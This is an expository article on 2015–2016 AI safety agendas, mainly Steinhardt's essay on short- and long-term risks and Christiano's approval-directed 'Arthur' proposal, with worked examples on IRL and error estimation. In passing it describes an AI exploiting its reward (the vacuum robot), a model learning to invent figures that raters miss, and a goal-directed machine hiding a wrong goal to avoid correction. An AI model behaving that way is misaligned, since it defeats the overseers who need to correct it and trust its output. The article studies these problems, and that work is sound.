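# Smaller AI safety agenda statements of 2015–2016: what they added and what became of their ideas

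## The smaller statements and how their influence can be judged

AI safety is a young field of research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm and how to keep people in control of them as they grow more capable. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2016, a fairly small number of researchers wrote agenda statements, which name problems for the field and argue that people should work on them. These texts varied widely in length and ambition. Three became standard references. The others were shorter or less cited, and included an essay by a doctoral student, a blog post about an imaginary assistant called Arthur, and a proposal for a research centre at Berkeley. Some of the ideas in these smaller texts now look familiar, but it is harder to establish whether later researchers found them there or somewhere else.

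### From Bostrom's book to the first grants

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a bestselling book about machines that outperform people in practically every field and the danger that such a machine would pursue a badly specified objective. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, issued an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. The breadth of the agreement prompted the entrepreneur Elon Musk to commit $10 million.

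That money started a grant programme. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015), the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Three of the projects, including one at Berkeley, concerned machines that learn what people prefer by watching them. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in learning theory, won support to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if involved. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the established institutes, Bostrom's and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, at about $1 million each. Spread over the three years that the grants could run, the $7 million came to roughly as much per year as those two spent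 together.

Applicants needed to know what to apply for, and researchers who had just heard that AI was dangerous wanted to know what specifically they could do about it. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a researcher on the advisory boards of two of the new institutes who wrote that the research questions "are beginning to be formulated".

The best-known agenda statement from 2015 is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the document behind the open letter. It listed topics from labour economics and the law of self-driving cars to software verification, and the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time *AI Magazine* printed the article. The paper that machine learning researchers tend to know best is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016. It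 described five ways an ordinary learning system can cause accidents, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. Olah (2016) explained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that the group wanted to tie it to real machine learning research. The oldest of the three famous documents is MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Jacob Steinhardt (2015) described the agenda's method as looking for problems that remain even in simplified settings, for instance with unlimited computing power, in the hope of generalising later.

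Steinhardt's essay is itself one of the smaller statements. He was a graduate student at Stanford and, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, a science advisor to that funder. He wrote for other AI researchers and asked them, particularly academics with machine learning expertise, to set out their own views. Two short pieces of the kind he wanted already existed: Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) and Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz's *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

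The other statements were written for different readers. The Future of Life Institute published *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) as a companion to the priorities document, with suggestions for potential grant applicants. At MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) wrote a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016. Christiano's blog post *Approval directed agents* (2014) described a machine that takes whichever action it predicts a person, after thinking it over, would rate most highly.

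| Statement | Author | Date | Form | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Approval directed agents* | Paul Christiano | 1 December 2014 | Blog post | People already thinking about AI safety |
| *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* | Future of Life Institute | 2015 | Long list of open questions | Possible grant applicants |
| *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* | Jacob Steinhardt | 2015 | Essay | Other AI researchers |
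| MIRI's agenda on machine learning systems | Taylor and colleagues | 2016 | Technical agenda | Machine learning and safety researchers |
| Founding proposal of the Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell and colleagues | 2016 | Research proposal | Funders |

Christiano's post, which has the first date in the table, appeared a month before the open letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it. He later added notes to the text, and in one he withdraws the conclusions of a whole section. Copies also went up on other sites, including one as part of a series about a more developed proposal. A reader of a late copy can therefore mistake his revised views for his original ones, which matters a good deal in judging who had an idea first.

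### Reward, preference and unfamiliar data

Most of the statements assume some machine learning vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers, much as a dog learns to sit because sitting brings a biscuit. The rule that produces the number is called the reward function, and the system's task is to maximise the total over time.

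The rule that scores a system's behavior can go wrong in many ways. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell's textbook, in which a designer asks a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as it can. The robot can also empty its container, so its best strategy is to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again, forever. The robot has not malfunctioned, and a faster or cleverer one would only repeat the cycle more efficiently. A better rule would have scored the cleanliness of the floor.

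In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for the behaviour. People make similar inferences constantly. If a colleague walks past the nearest café every morning to reach one two streets away, we naturally conclude that she prefers the coffee there. That conclusion would be wrong if she had simply never noticed the nearer café, so IRL needs assumptions about how well people pursue their own goals. One of the first funded projects, led by Owain Evans, set out to weaken the usual assumption that people plan optimally, since people procrastinate, act on impulse and choose worse routes than a mapping program does. Observation alone also can't single out one reward function, because a function that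 gives zero to everything makes every behaviour optimal. Steinhardt called IRL "a very nascent framework" in 2015, when designers still wrote the goals of almost all systems by hand.

Value alignment, the wider aim that IRL might serve, means making a machine's actions serve what the people it works for want. If someone asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome and gets a departure at four in the morning with two changes, the assistant has done what was asked but not what the traveller wanted. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a particular entity. This definition doesn't specify whose values those should be, and neither do most of the statements of 2015 and 2016.

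Distributional shift, the last of the basic ideas, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and has little to do with goals. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer has the same trouble on ice in January, but can feel the car slide. Amodei and colleagues worried especially about silent failures, in which a system makes bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs and gives no indication that they may be wrong. Their everyday example was speech recognition, where systems of the time were usually overconfident in their wrong transcriptions of noisy or accented speech.

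### Three grades of evidence for influence

Near the end of *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues write that two of them had earlier "written informally about safety in AI systems" and that "these postings provided inspiration for parts of the present document". One reference is to Christiano's blog. The other is very probably to Steinhardt's essay, because the paper also cites that essay for its central argument that accidents matter in almost any engineering discipline and perhaps more in AI. Cited descent, in which a later work names an earlier text as its source, is the best evidence of influence in the written record, and here it ties two of the smaller statements to one of the famous ones.

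Even so, the sentence does not identify the parts. It also doesn't show whether the paper would have looked different without the postings, since the same two people would still have been involved. A more specific acknowledgement is better evidence. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016, names Christiano as the source of one particular problem, informed oversight, which is the problem of letting an overseer know enough of what a machine knows to judge its actions.

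Citations can also mislead readers about who wrote a document. Steinhardt's reference list credits the Future of Life Institute's survey to Dewey, Russell and Tegmark, but the survey's introduction thanks them for their work on a different document, the research priorities. A missing citation proves little, since academic authors often leave out blog posts and rarely cite conversations.

Shared authorship, where someone who wrote the earlier text also wrote the later one or did the later work, is weaker evidence. Christiano joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). Steinhardt co-wrote the problem list *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) with three others, six years after his own list. Each man could have brought his earlier ideas to the later work. He may equally have changed his mind or deferred to his co-authors,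 and the earlier text itself may have played no part.

The size of the field weakens this evidence further. Open Philanthropy named two scientific advisors with whom it had informally discussed the future of AI, Dario Amodei (then at Baidu) and Steinhardt. Steinhardt thanked Christiano and Soares for comments on a draft of his essay. A year later Amodei, Steinhardt and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and thanked Jessica Taylor of MIRI for discussions. In a circle this small, an overlap of names is not much more likely if a text was influential than if nobody read it, so the overlap is only weak evidence of influence.

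The weakest evidence of influence is resemblance with no documented link between the earlier idea and the later one. Distributional shift is an example. Steinhardt's essay describes a classifier that loses much of its accuracy on a second, similar-looking set of data. *Concrete Problems* describes a robot that takes habits from an office to a factory floor. The MIRI talk describes a program that has seen only house cats and dogs and must then decide whether a wild cat is a cat. These similarities don't establish influence, because machine learning researchers had studied the problem for years under names such as domain adaptation and transfer learning. Steinhardt took his example from a 2006 paper, and all three texts could have drawn on that literature independently. Resemblance is persuasive only when the later work repeats something peculiar to the earlier one, such as an unusual term,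 an odd example or a mistake.

An idea's influence doesn't show whether it was good. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe", and proposed that the field look for ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. More than twenty years later, Amodei and colleagues cited that paper as a forerunner, but noted that problems such as side effects had still received little study. A sound proposal can have little influence because no one yet has a system to try it on, because the right people don't read the blog where it appeared, or because a cruder method works well enough. A mistaken idea can also spread widely because it appears in a famous text.

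Citations and careers are evidence only of influence, so judging whether the ideas were right takes other evidence. Readers can check the arguments in the texts step by step. Researchers turned some of the proposals into mathematics by defining a game between a person and a machine and proving what the machine would do in it, though such a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. They tested other proposals in experiments with assistants that have to work out their user's goal and with systems that learn from human approval. Deployed systems provide the most direct test of the risks that the statements predicted, but a commercial product differs from its predecessor in many ways at once, so comparing the two rarely isolates a cause.

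## Jacob Steinhardt's 2015 essay on short-term and long-term challenges

Many AI researchers of the time would discuss faults in existing systems but thought it too early to discuss machines that outperform people. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled watching all four White House symposia on AI research that summer and often hearing researchers insist that talks cover only short-term issues. Steinhardt had written *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* for such researchers a year earlier, arguing that they had reason to work on both short-term and long-term issues.

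Steinhardt held that AI, including the systems of 2015, deserves the same safety engineering as other technologies, such as bridges. He tentatively thought it also deserves precautions that engineers would not normally take, but only in the long term. He expected AI to do humanity more good than harm. He found it reasonable, in the abstract, to postpone the discussion until the field had advanced, but replied that researchers already understood some of the risks and that work on them would often make existing systems more useful too.

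### The standard of a bridge

Engineers can say what load a bridge will carry because they understand its materials and can inspect its parts. Steinhardt wanted AI systems to be similarly transparent, modular and robust, and to work under well-understood assumptions. He thought machine learning had no good methods for achieving any of this. He saw the problem in the models that learning programs produce, not in his colleagues' programming, and he praised several of their open-source tools. Even when a learning algorithm's code is easy to read, the model it builds from data is a mass of numbers that nobody wrote.

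Such a model is opaque because it may consist of hundreds of thousands of parameters that mean little individually. When a model made a mistake, practitioners typically looked for the inputs that had contributed most to the error. Steinhardt thought this took too much effort even for narrow systems.

Learned models are also monolithic. A programmer can replace one part of an ordinary program without changing the rest, as long as the new part accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. A learned model has no such parts. Developers often chain several small models, but each one has adapted to the particular output of the one before it, so improving one model can make the next perform worse.

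To show that the models are fragile, Steinhardt cited a result by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu on a named-entity classifier, a program that picks out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. It was right 92% of the time on one set of data but only 58% of the time on another that looked much the same. The general point doesn't depend on this single example, since training on one kind of data doesn't guarantee accuracy on another, but the example shows how far accuracy can fall when a person would barely notice the change.

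Steinhardt's last complaint was that models were "poorly understood", by which he meant that researchers could not predict when a model would work. This differs from opacity, which concerns the model's inner workings. A doctor may know from trials that a drug works in adults, without knowing how, but not know whether it works in infants. Theory could guarantee good performance on data from the same source as the training data, and in a few other cases, but it was of very little practical use for predicting performance in new situations.

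Steinhardt did not expect machine learning researchers to dispute this list, but he complained that they put far less effort into addressing the defects than into extending what the models could do. The comparison with bridges does not establish how much safety a particular model needs, since a program that sorts holiday photographs can fail quite often without hurting anyone. It is more persuasive for the safety-critical uses that, as Steinhardt noted, developers already had in mind.

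### Five possible catastrophes

Steinhardt thought that an AI system that harms a few people creates a legal liability, but that only a danger to a large fraction of the world's population would justify a major effort to take extra precautions. He described five such dangers in the essay.

Steinhardt's most detailed example is AI-aided cyber-attack. Attacks were becoming more common, and more physical devices, such as cars, were going online. A small group could use AI to seize many of these devices at once and turn them into weapons. Unlike nuclear fission, AI needs no rare raw material, so governments would find its spread very difficult to control. A group with little computing power could begin by hijacking other people's machines, and the largest network of hijacked computers so far had reached 30 million. Autonomous weapons worried him for similar reasons. Terrorists and governments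 could both use small, cheap drones that are hard to detect, and a powerful weapon could also do great damage by malfunctioning.

Mis-optimisation is the danger described in Bostrom's book, in which a highly capable system acquires great power, pursues too narrow a goal and harms people along the way. Steinhardt also feared that AI might automate many jobs faster than governments could respond, causing a spike in unemployment that might destabilise societies as well as hurt the people out of work. Finally, he worried that people would increasingly delegate to opaque systems. He blamed opacity for problems such as the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and thought people might eventually become unable to intervene in systems that ran parts of the economy or the government.

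Steinhardt considered each of these dangers unlikely but not implausible, and gave two reasons to worry about them as a group. First, small risks can add up to a large one. If each of the five had a 5% chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Second, he thought that several near-misses in one technology might point to an underlying principle that makes it dangerous. The second reason somewhat weakens the first, because if the dangers share a cause, they will tend to occur together or not at all, and the chance of at least one is then lower than 23%.

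The list also mixes dangers that call for different remedies. Someone who uses AI to attack a power grid has a system that does what its user wants, so better control over AI would not help the victims and might help the attacker. The question of how to give a machine the right values is relevant mainly to mis-optimisation, and also to a worry that Steinhardt added after the five dangers on his list. He thought AI would eventually outperform people in essentially every domain, though not soon, and doubted that humanity would then keep direct influence over its own future unless it had taken specific measures.

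### Why wrong values could go uncorrected

Steinhardt gave four reasons why AI might be harder to control than other things people build. A system that acts like an agent has so many possible ways to pursue a goal that people may not intuitively anticipate the one it takes. A system that learns from experience and runs much faster than a brain may change too quickly for engineers to proceed by trial and error. AI systems will also have an open-ended range of tasks. A bridge mainly has to stay up, and engineers can reason about that from a few measurable properties such as tensile strength, but nobody has a comparable list for a system that might do almost anything.

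Steinhardt's remaining reason, the most original part of the essay, is that existing methods made it easy for a machine to acquire knowledge but hard for it to acquire values, and that better technology would not remove the difference. He argued that a system with a false belief will sooner or later make a wrong prediction and can notice the error, whereas a system with the wrong goal may pursue it successfully and never encounter evidence of a mistake. Factual learning is often supervised, meaning that the data include the right answers, while value learning is at most weakly supervised. Capability is therefore easier to improve than values, and a system could become powerful before its goals were right.

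Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion through his orthogonality thesis, which holds that beliefs and values are independent. Steinhardt rejected the strongest form of that thesis. His own argument assumes only that some errors come to light faster than others, and it leaves open whether any level of intelligence could be combined with any goal.

Experience exposes a false belief only when the system meets a case where the belief matters and can see how the case turns out. The named-entity classifier was wrong 42% of the time on the new data, and it could not have discovered this from the data unless someone supplied the right answers. People also keep many false beliefs because they never have to act on them. The difference between beliefs and values is therefore one of degree, and Steinhardt allowed for this when he wrote that reality informs knowledge regularly and values weakly.

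A stronger reason to accept the asymmetry is that errors in reasoning tend to hurt performance in many subjects. A system that misjudges statistical evidence will do badly in astronomy, economics and most other subjects, so training on any of them will help correct the fault. A system indifferent to human welfare may be no worse at astronomy, so its goals will improve only if someone deliberately trains for them.

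The argument is weaker where it treats learning about values as one problem. What people want is a fact about the world, and a system that is wrong about it will make wrong predictions. If an assistant wrongly infers that its user prefers tea, it will predict tea when she keeps making coffee. Experience therefore corrects knowledge of human values as it corrects other knowledge. The asymmetry applies to the goals the system itself pursues, which can differ from what it knows people want, just as a con artist can understand his victim's hopes very well without sharing them.

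Steinhardt's own worry about learning from behaviour lies somewhere between the two. People often act immorally, their values change over time, and they are sometimes wrong about what they value. A system could therefore predict their behaviour accurately without learning what they would endorse, and more experience would improve only its predictions of their behaviour.

### Learning values from text and ratings

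Learning about human values is now much less of an obstacle for machines than it was in 2015, when Steinhardt had good reason to think they would struggle with it. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of human writing, much of which concerns what people admire, resent, forgive or find cruel. A model with a poor grasp of these things predicts the text less well, so training corrects its mistakes about them just as it corrects mistakes about geography.

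However, prediction alone doesn't determine what a system will try to do. A model trained on both letters of condolence and blackmail notes can continue either. Developers therefore add training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns from people's judgements of its outputs. In this training, a person signals that the system has gone wrong by giving its output a low mark.

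The marks depend on the rater's judgment, however. Suppose a model writes a summary that includes an invented but plausible sales figure. A rater who doesn't check the figure gives the summary a high mark, and the training makes such inventions more likely. A system that predicts next month's sales avoids this problem because its predictions can be compared with the actual sales. The asymmetry therefore remains, but in a narrower form. People can correct a system's aims where they see the consequences and judge them well, but they may reinforce faults they miss. Commercial pressure works similarly, since customers abandon products whose failures annoy them but not those whose failures they never notice.

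### Near-term research and the paradigmatic gap

Steinhardt thought researchers could make important progress straight away, and he proposed five directions. The most direct response to the asymmetry was value learning, in which algorithms learn goals instead of having programmers write them by hand. He named IRL as one framework and wanted others. Because people's behaviour is an unreliable guide to their values, he also asked for better theory of weakly supervised learning, including guarantees that, under well-understood assumptions, a method would recover something it could not observe directly.

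His third direction was formal specification and verification, in which engineers write down precisely what a system must do and then prove that it does it. Proofs about large systems were already very difficult, but writing down the requirement could be harder still. Even for a program that transcribes speech almost perfectly, Steinhardt didn't know what language could be used to state that it does so. He wanted better techniques for making AI reasoning transparent, and mentioned Christiano's "advisor games" as one possible way to make that idea precise. His last direction was strategic assessment, which covered forecasts of job losses, studies of how attackers might use machine learning, and thought experiments about advanced systems. Economists and security experts would do some of this work. Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University*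 (2015) records an interview with him on a question of this kind. The funder wanted to know whether some computer security research had little value at present but would matter greatly once AI was more advanced, and might take decades to complete.

The proposal assumes that work on current systems will still be useful for much more advanced ones. In 2018 a researcher who had just attended an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety challenged this assumption by describing a "paradigmatic gap", using the example of New York in the 1890s. The city had more than 100,000 horses, whose manure threatened public health, and a sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove it. Cars then made that problem irrelevant and created others that the planner could not have foreseen. Some problems remained, since cars also run people over, but airbags and stop lights were not developed from the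 methods that protected pedestrians from runaway horses.

The same might happen in AI research. Researchers in 2018 assumed that a system is trained before it is used, learns by small adjustments to its parameters, and has a distinct task or objective. The objector thought most such assumptions would probably be obsolete within decades. Early reviewers, including Steinhardt and Christiano, suggested that safety research might still carry over. The objector accepted this for the most philosophical work but doubted it for the rest.

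Later developments have partly supported both sides. Developers still build their most capable systems by adjusting the parameters of neural networks, so that assumption has held. But they now rely much less on separate classifiers for separate tasks and much more on general models that take instructions in ordinary language. The problems Steinhardt described are still relevant after this change. The newest models have far more parameters than those he called opaque, and they too can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Particular solutions have lasted less well, because a method designed for a classifier with ten possible answers may not apply to a system that writes essays.

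The directions also differ in how vulnerable they are to changes in machine learning methods. Forecasts of unemployment hardly depend on how a machine learns, and the question of what people value will outlast any algorithm, but a technique for interpreting one type of network could become worthless within a few years. Steinhardt partly addressed this risk, since he expected many of the projects to improve existing systems anyway. That expectation also weakens his argument, because a project worth doing for its immediate benefits needs no justification from the distant future. The objector thought that researchers should then simply present it as making machine learning better. In *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) was still trying to connect failures in current systems to the failures that people feared in future ones.

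### Estimating errors without an answer key

Steinhardt later wrote several agenda papers. *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, a Future of Life Institute profile in his own words, mentions three of them but not the 2015 essay. His technical work shows more clearly what he did about the research directions he had proposed.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, addressed the problem that the named-entity classifier illustrates. They asked whether one can estimate how often a model is wrong on unlabeled data that is very different from its training data.

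A simpler case shows why this is possible. Suppose three people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the examiner has lost the answer key. The shares they get right are p₁, p₂ and p₃, and their mistakes are independent. The first two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). The three possible pairs give three such equations with three unknowns, which the examiner can solve without the answer key. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, either each person is right 90% of the time or each is right only 10% of the time, because people who are wrong 90% of the time agree as often as people who are right 90% of the time.

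Steinhardt and Liang replaced the three people with three parts, or "views", of each input. Given the true class of the input, the views must be statistically independent. The model's loss, a number that measures how wrong it is, must also split into separate contributions from the views:

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

Here x is the input, y is its true class, and A is a term that doesn't depend on y. The method uses the way the three views vary together in the unlabelled data to estimate a table M_v for each view v and the share π_j of inputs that belong to each class j. The entry in row i and column j of M_v is the average value of f_v for class i when the true class is j. The expected loss is the average of A minus the sum, over all classes j and views v, of π_j times the entry of M_v in row j and column j.

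They proved that the number of examples required grows with the number of classes and the desired precision, but not with the size of the input or the model. The new data can differ from the training data by any amount, provided the three views remain independent. The method has a limitation that corresponds to the second solution in the examiner's puzzle. If the meanings of "0" and "1" had been swapped since training, the method could not detect this from unlabelled data, so it assumes that the model still matches the right labels on average.

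For the experiments, they modified a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then dimmed the test images by varying amounts. They trained a model on 10,000 undistorted examples and accurately estimated its error across the whole range of distortion. Retraining the model with unlabelled data made it worse than the original when the images had changed only a little, but much more robust when they had changed a lot.

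The result closely matches what Steinhardt had asked for in the essay, a guarantee of recovering something unobserved under an assumption that researchers understand. Its main weakness is that assumption, which requires the views to be independent. The digits had three independent views because Steinhardt and Liang constructed them that way, whereas the parts of an ordinary photograph share lighting, a camera and a subject. They called the independence requirement the most restrictive part of the method and left open what happens when the views are partly dependent. The paper does not cite the essay and lists a 2015 talk by the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou among its motivations, so the link between the two texts is Steinhardt's authorship.

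### Good predictions, wrong values

Steinhardt returned to value learning in 2017 and stated the asymmetry more precisely in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. He observed that machine learning is very good at predicting things that appear in the data, such as which drink a customer buys. The customer's preferences are a latent variable, which means they never appear in the data and the model has to infer them. Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the inference is right.

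A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process. In that case, with enough data, better prediction generally leads to the right parameters. If no setting matches, the model is mis-specified and more data may not help. For example, fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² gives a slope of about 1 with evenly spread points between 0 and 1, and about 5 with evenly spread points between 2 and 3. Neither is the true slope, because the curve doesn't have one, and adding more points from the same range would not change the result.

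The same thing can happen with preferences. If people buy cold drinks on warm days and the data omit the temperature, a model may attribute the preference to some other factor that varied with the weather. Steinhardt suggested judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including hypothetical ones, and not only on data like its training data. He admitted it was unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes the hypothetical cases.

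A follow-up post applied the argument to IRL. Steinhardt and Evans listed several mistakes that can lead an observer to misread a person's values, such as being wrong about what she knows or how far ahead she is planning. They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One program assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random slips. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finally did the task, it treated the whole sequence as noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. Another program allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the near future, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Because Alice is invented, the simulation shows how the error can arise but gives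 little evidence of how common it would be with real people.

In their other example, a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. The correct explanation adds only one percentage point of accuracy, and a small flaw elsewhere in the program's model of her could cancel that gain. Steinhardt and Evans considered the reply that a program that correctly modelled her goal would also predict the finer details of how she works. They thought this reasonable but not reassuring, because in language modelling, simple methods that treated sentences as strings of words had predicted text better than methods built on grammatical structure.

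A commenter on a repost of the 2017 piece objected that a capable AI would not keep fitting a line to a curve, but would try other models until one fitted. This answers the example of the line, where new data soon reveal the mistake, but helps less with the example of the boring work, where the wrong explanation fits almost as well as the right one. A system able to find the right model of a person would also already be very capable before it had learned that person's values, which is the order of events Steinhardt warned about in 2015.

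Another reader doubted that anyone could write a well-specified model of a person without modelling every neuron. Skalse and Abate started from a similar concern in a later mathematical paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that the usual models of how preferences lead to behaviour, including the assumption that people act optimally, are all much simpler than the real relationship and therefore mis-specified. The practical question for IRL is then how wrong a model of a person can be before the values inferred from it become misleading.

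## Paul Christiano's posts on approval-directed agents

Inverse reinforcement learning has a machine infer what a person values and then act on the result, so an error in the inference can affect everything the machine does afterwards. Christiano proposed a method that needs much less inference. The machine would predict, one decision at a time, which action the person would approve of, without having to work out what that person ultimately wants. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a later guide to his work, likewise describes the machine as learning to optimise for people's short-term approval rather than learning their values.

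Christiano described the practical need in another document from 2014, which he later abridged as *The Steering Problem* (2018). He imagined that programmers already had components that could predict, plan and reason as well as a particular person, whom he called Hugh. The steering problem is to use these components to build a program as useful as Hugh would be if he sincerely wanted to help. His example is a program that runs an academic conference. Its owners could try to specify everything that makes a conference good, but they would probably never finish the list. They could have the program imitate successful organisers, but it would never do better than them. They could tell it to maximise their satisfaction, but a thorough measure of satisfaction is expensive, and with a superficial one the program would design the conference to score well on that measure.

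### How Arthur chooses an action

In *Approval directed agents*, the judgement of a human overseer, Hugh, guides a machine called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't usually have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts his ratings.

A goal-directed machine instead predicts the outcome of each action and takes the one that best serves its goal. Suppose a chess program finds a queen sacrifice that wins fifteen moves later. A program with the goal of winning plays it. Arthur plays it only if it expects that Hugh, after long thought, would rate the sacrifice highly. Consequences still matter, because Christiano wanted Hugh to give higher ratings to actions from which he expects better results, but the choice depends on Hugh's forecast of those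 results.

The weaker of the two therefore limits how good the decisions can be. Arthur will pass over the queen sacrifice if he understands it but predicts a low rating because Hugh would see only a lost queen. He will also pass over it if Hugh would recognise it as brilliant but Arthur can't tell that he would. Such an agent seems to offer little to a Hugh who could play the game himself.

Christiano answered that the hypothetical Hugh can be far more capable than the real one. Arthur can predict how Hugh would judge a split-second decision if he had days to think, powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also judge steps much smaller than a chess move, such as Arthur's choice of which line of play to examine next. Arthur can make billions of such choices, and the whole system can become much smarter than Hugh.

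These additions are risky because a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation, which would make his ratings of little use to the real Hugh. Christiano thought it much safer to have the person think for a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. He expected more exotic overseers to come later, in small steps.

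A programmer also has to tell Arthur what "Hugh's rating" means. Christiano's easy case was a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The programmer asks the system how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. If the system handles only exact mathematical statements, the programmer needs a formal definition of Hugh's considered judgement, and Christiano was hesitant about the definitions he had written. The hardest case was a system that learns only from examples of actions and their ratings. Christiano thought this version was promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

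### A bridge that may collapse

Even a perfectly defined rating can lead Arthur to a bad decision if Hugh uses the scale carelessly. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, so Arthur drives across because that is the action most likely to be best.

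A safe but slightly slower detour, which is not in the original example, makes the calculation easier to follow. If the bridge holds, driving is best and the detour gets 0. If the bridge collapses, the detour is best and driving gets 0. The expected ratings are:

Driving: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur risks a fatal fall to save a few minutes because, on an all-or-nothing scale, a needless delay gets the same rating as a collapse. Hugh would probably not take that risk himself if he knew only what Arthur knows.

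One remedy is for Hugh to grade actions by how good or bad their outcomes are. Suppose he gives driving a 1 if the bridge holds and a 0 if it collapses, but gives the detour 0.995 either way. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the detour now rates higher. This works only if the detour's rating is above 0.99, so Hugh must treat a wasted detour as less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse.

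Christiano's other remedy was for Hugh to judge the decision by the information available at the time, giving a high rating only if Arthur drove across knowing that the bridge was safe. He thought Hugh should probably use both remedies. The second remedy requires Hugh to find out what Arthur knew, which is often difficult.

### What Christiano expected to gain

Bostrom used the term "indirect normativity" for defining what is good by describing how to tell what is good. Christiano thought this idea covered the most credible proposals for giving a powerful machine its goals, but an overseer who judges outcomes directly might have to evaluate the whole future of the universe. Approval-direction instead lets developers start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale both up together. The process requires only that each overseer can recognise a real improvement and approves of moving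 to a more capable overseer. This may be optimistic, since people often disagree about who is wiser than they are.

The scheme also locks in few decisions. A machine with the wrong goal may never correct it, because changing the goal would make the present one harder to achieve. When an unforeseen situation arises, Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of, so nobody has to decide in advance what it should do. If Hugh wants it to, Arthur can look for flaws in its own reasoning, repair them, or adopt a different overseer. One reader of a later copy objected to letting Arthur change overseers, because a manipulator would have to persuade Hugh only once to give up his role.

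Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would become a lazy assistant, and Hugh would soon notice. A goal-directed machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its owner would correct it. This argument is most convincing for visible, reversible faults. It doesn't cover errors that raters miss, such as the invented sales figure in the model's summary.

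### Strengthening the overseer

If the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of the decisions, improving Arthur requires improving Hugh. *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, which the website Arbital copied from Christiano's blog, describes how to do this. An agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee another that is slightly smarter still. This can continue until it reaches the limits of the available technology.

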